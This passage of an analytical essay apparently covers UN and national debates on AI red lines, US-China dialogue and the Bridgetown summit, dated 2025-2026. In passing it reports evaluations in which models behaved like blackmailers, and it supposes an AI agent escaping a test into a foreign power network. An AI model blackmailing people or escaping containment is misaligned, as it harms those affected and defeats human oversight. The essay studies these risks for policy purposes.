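Türk's remark about escape and blackmail comes close to a red line on behaviour. As Stanciuc notes, more than one laboratory has published evaluations in which models behaved like blackmailers. If governments applied Türk's words literally, they would have to treat several existing models as too powerful. Before adopting such a rule, negotiators would need to answer at least four questions:

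1. Does the behaviour count if researchers designed the test to provoke it?
2. Is one occurrence enough, or must the model do it at some minimum rate?
3. Must the developer retrain the model, keep it off the market or delete it?
4. Who runs the test and checks the result?

California's rules for incident reports exclude deception in evaluations designed to provoke it. An international rule that copied this exclusion would miss much of the early evidence, but a rule without it could discourage testing, because companies that look harder for behavior such as blackmail will find more of it. Common tests run by outsiders would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, so Türk's request for independent verification is a necessary part of his proposal for red lines.

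Türk addressed the request to countries that host AI companies and to those in the supply chain. The supply chain includes the Netherlands, which makes machines that chip factories depend on, and several developing countries that mine the necessary minerals. These countries could refuse to supply a developer that crossed a red line, though each would lose business by acting alone. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that countries were bringing competing proposals on AI to the Human Rights Council at the time.

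Governments have so far found it easier to endorse the principle of human control over AI than to set specific limits on it. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for measures that countries could enforce at once. He wanted companies to need licences before developing or releasing systems, executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm, and countries to exclude unsafe companies from their markets.

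He also wanted a halt to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. This is the closest of his demands to a red line, but it would be hard to define. Developers reportedly already use AI to write most of their new code, so regulators would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from ordinary automation. His other demands are more practical because a national legislature could adopt them without waiting for the UN, although a small country that excluded a company would lose access to the company's products and probably not change its behaviour.

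### Washington, Beijing and the authority of the UN

The United States rejected a governing role for the UN on AI in both 2025 and 2026. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that he also called ideological fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. A year later, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

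Kratsios's statement leaves room for talks that do not give an international body authority. In 2025 the United States argued that broad overregulation centralises power, holds back innovation and makes tyrannical use of AI more likely. The worry about centralised power is reasonable, and Türk and Bengio share a version of it when they object to the power of a few companies. It is a much less convincing objection to the UN's present bodies, because the Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot regulate anyone and the United States can veto any binding measure in the Security Council. The American concern must therefore be mainly about what the talks might lead to.

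China took the opposite position. Its executive vice-foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the 2025 debate that countries should reach a consensus on global AI governance and steer development towards inclusiveness. Many developing countries agreed that there should be international rules. Panama asked for a regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone wanted one that would limit the power of a few countries and private companies. China's support for the UN has placed few constraints on it so far, because no UN body can restrict its developers and it has a veto. If fully applied, Sierra Leone's proposal would restrict Chinese companies as well as American ones.

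The United States and China have meanwhile set up a way to discuss AI incidents without the UN. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement narrow.

A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped a test and entered a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened before China retaliated. The two governments could accept such a channel, perhaps because it doesn't require them to agree about extinction or human rights.

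The US-China channel would do nothing for most other countries. It had no part in Australia's breach, because that involved an American company and an Australian database. Guterres and the briefers at the Security Council wanted countries to learn from one another's incidents, but other countries would learn nothing from what Washington and Beijing told each other privately unless one of the two chose to share it.

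President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it. Both countries therefore accept the language of human control, at least in speeches, but outsiders cannot tell what either has promised to do.

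### Bridgetown and a framework within a year

Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown that ended on 23 November 2026 and issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), was for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

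It is unusual to address dangerous models and access to AI together. The summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on dangerous models, and the one in New Delhi on access. In Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Testing connects the two subjects, as Pakistan's delegate had argued at the Global Dialogue.

Participants proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. A health ministry could use such a pool to adapt an open model to a local language or to check a foreign product before buying it. Xinhua's report gives no figure for a "basic" level and no details of who would pay, who would own the chips or how countries would divide the time on them. These details would determine whether a pool was much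 use for safety, since testing might come last if ministries had to compete with businesses for time. The proposed initiative on human control is even vaguer, as the report names neither its members nor its powers. Most developers of frontier models are in countries that would have to agree to be bound by it.

At the end of the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He asked member states to develop it within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight. He said countries needed a shared understanding of new risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

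The UN Secretary-General gave the Security Council more detail the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to check risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. He named three main risks to peace: AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race that consumes energy, water and minerals. He warned, too, that an AI divide could cause other divides. He did not list loss of control separately, although it had been the main subject of the Council's meeting two months earlier.

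The proposal covers all three framings, but the reported speeches omit most of the details it would need to work, including whether the framework would be a treaty or a set of voluntary principles. The General Assembly could adopt principles within a year, but they would not be binding. A treaty would take longer to have any effect. Governments negotiated the 1992 climate convention in about 15 months, and it took nearly two more years to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI treaty has been open for signature for more than two years and still lacks three ratifications.

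"Independent oversight" is equally open to interpretation. It could mean a scientific body that publishes assessments, as the Panel already does, or inspectors with the right to enter laboratories and examine models. Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would refuse inspectors, and without US consent they would have no access to most of the leading developers. "Common baselines" also need to be specified. A baseline on biological weapons could draw on laws in California and the EU, but no government has yet defined how much risk of losing control of AI is too much.

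Past deadlines give little reason for confidence. In September 2025 Guterres asked for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, but in November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one. The Global Call's deadline for an agreement on red lines is the end of December, and no agreement is in place. Guterres's term ends the same day, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework. The UN's next chance to bring all governments together on AI is the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres allowed for the framework.
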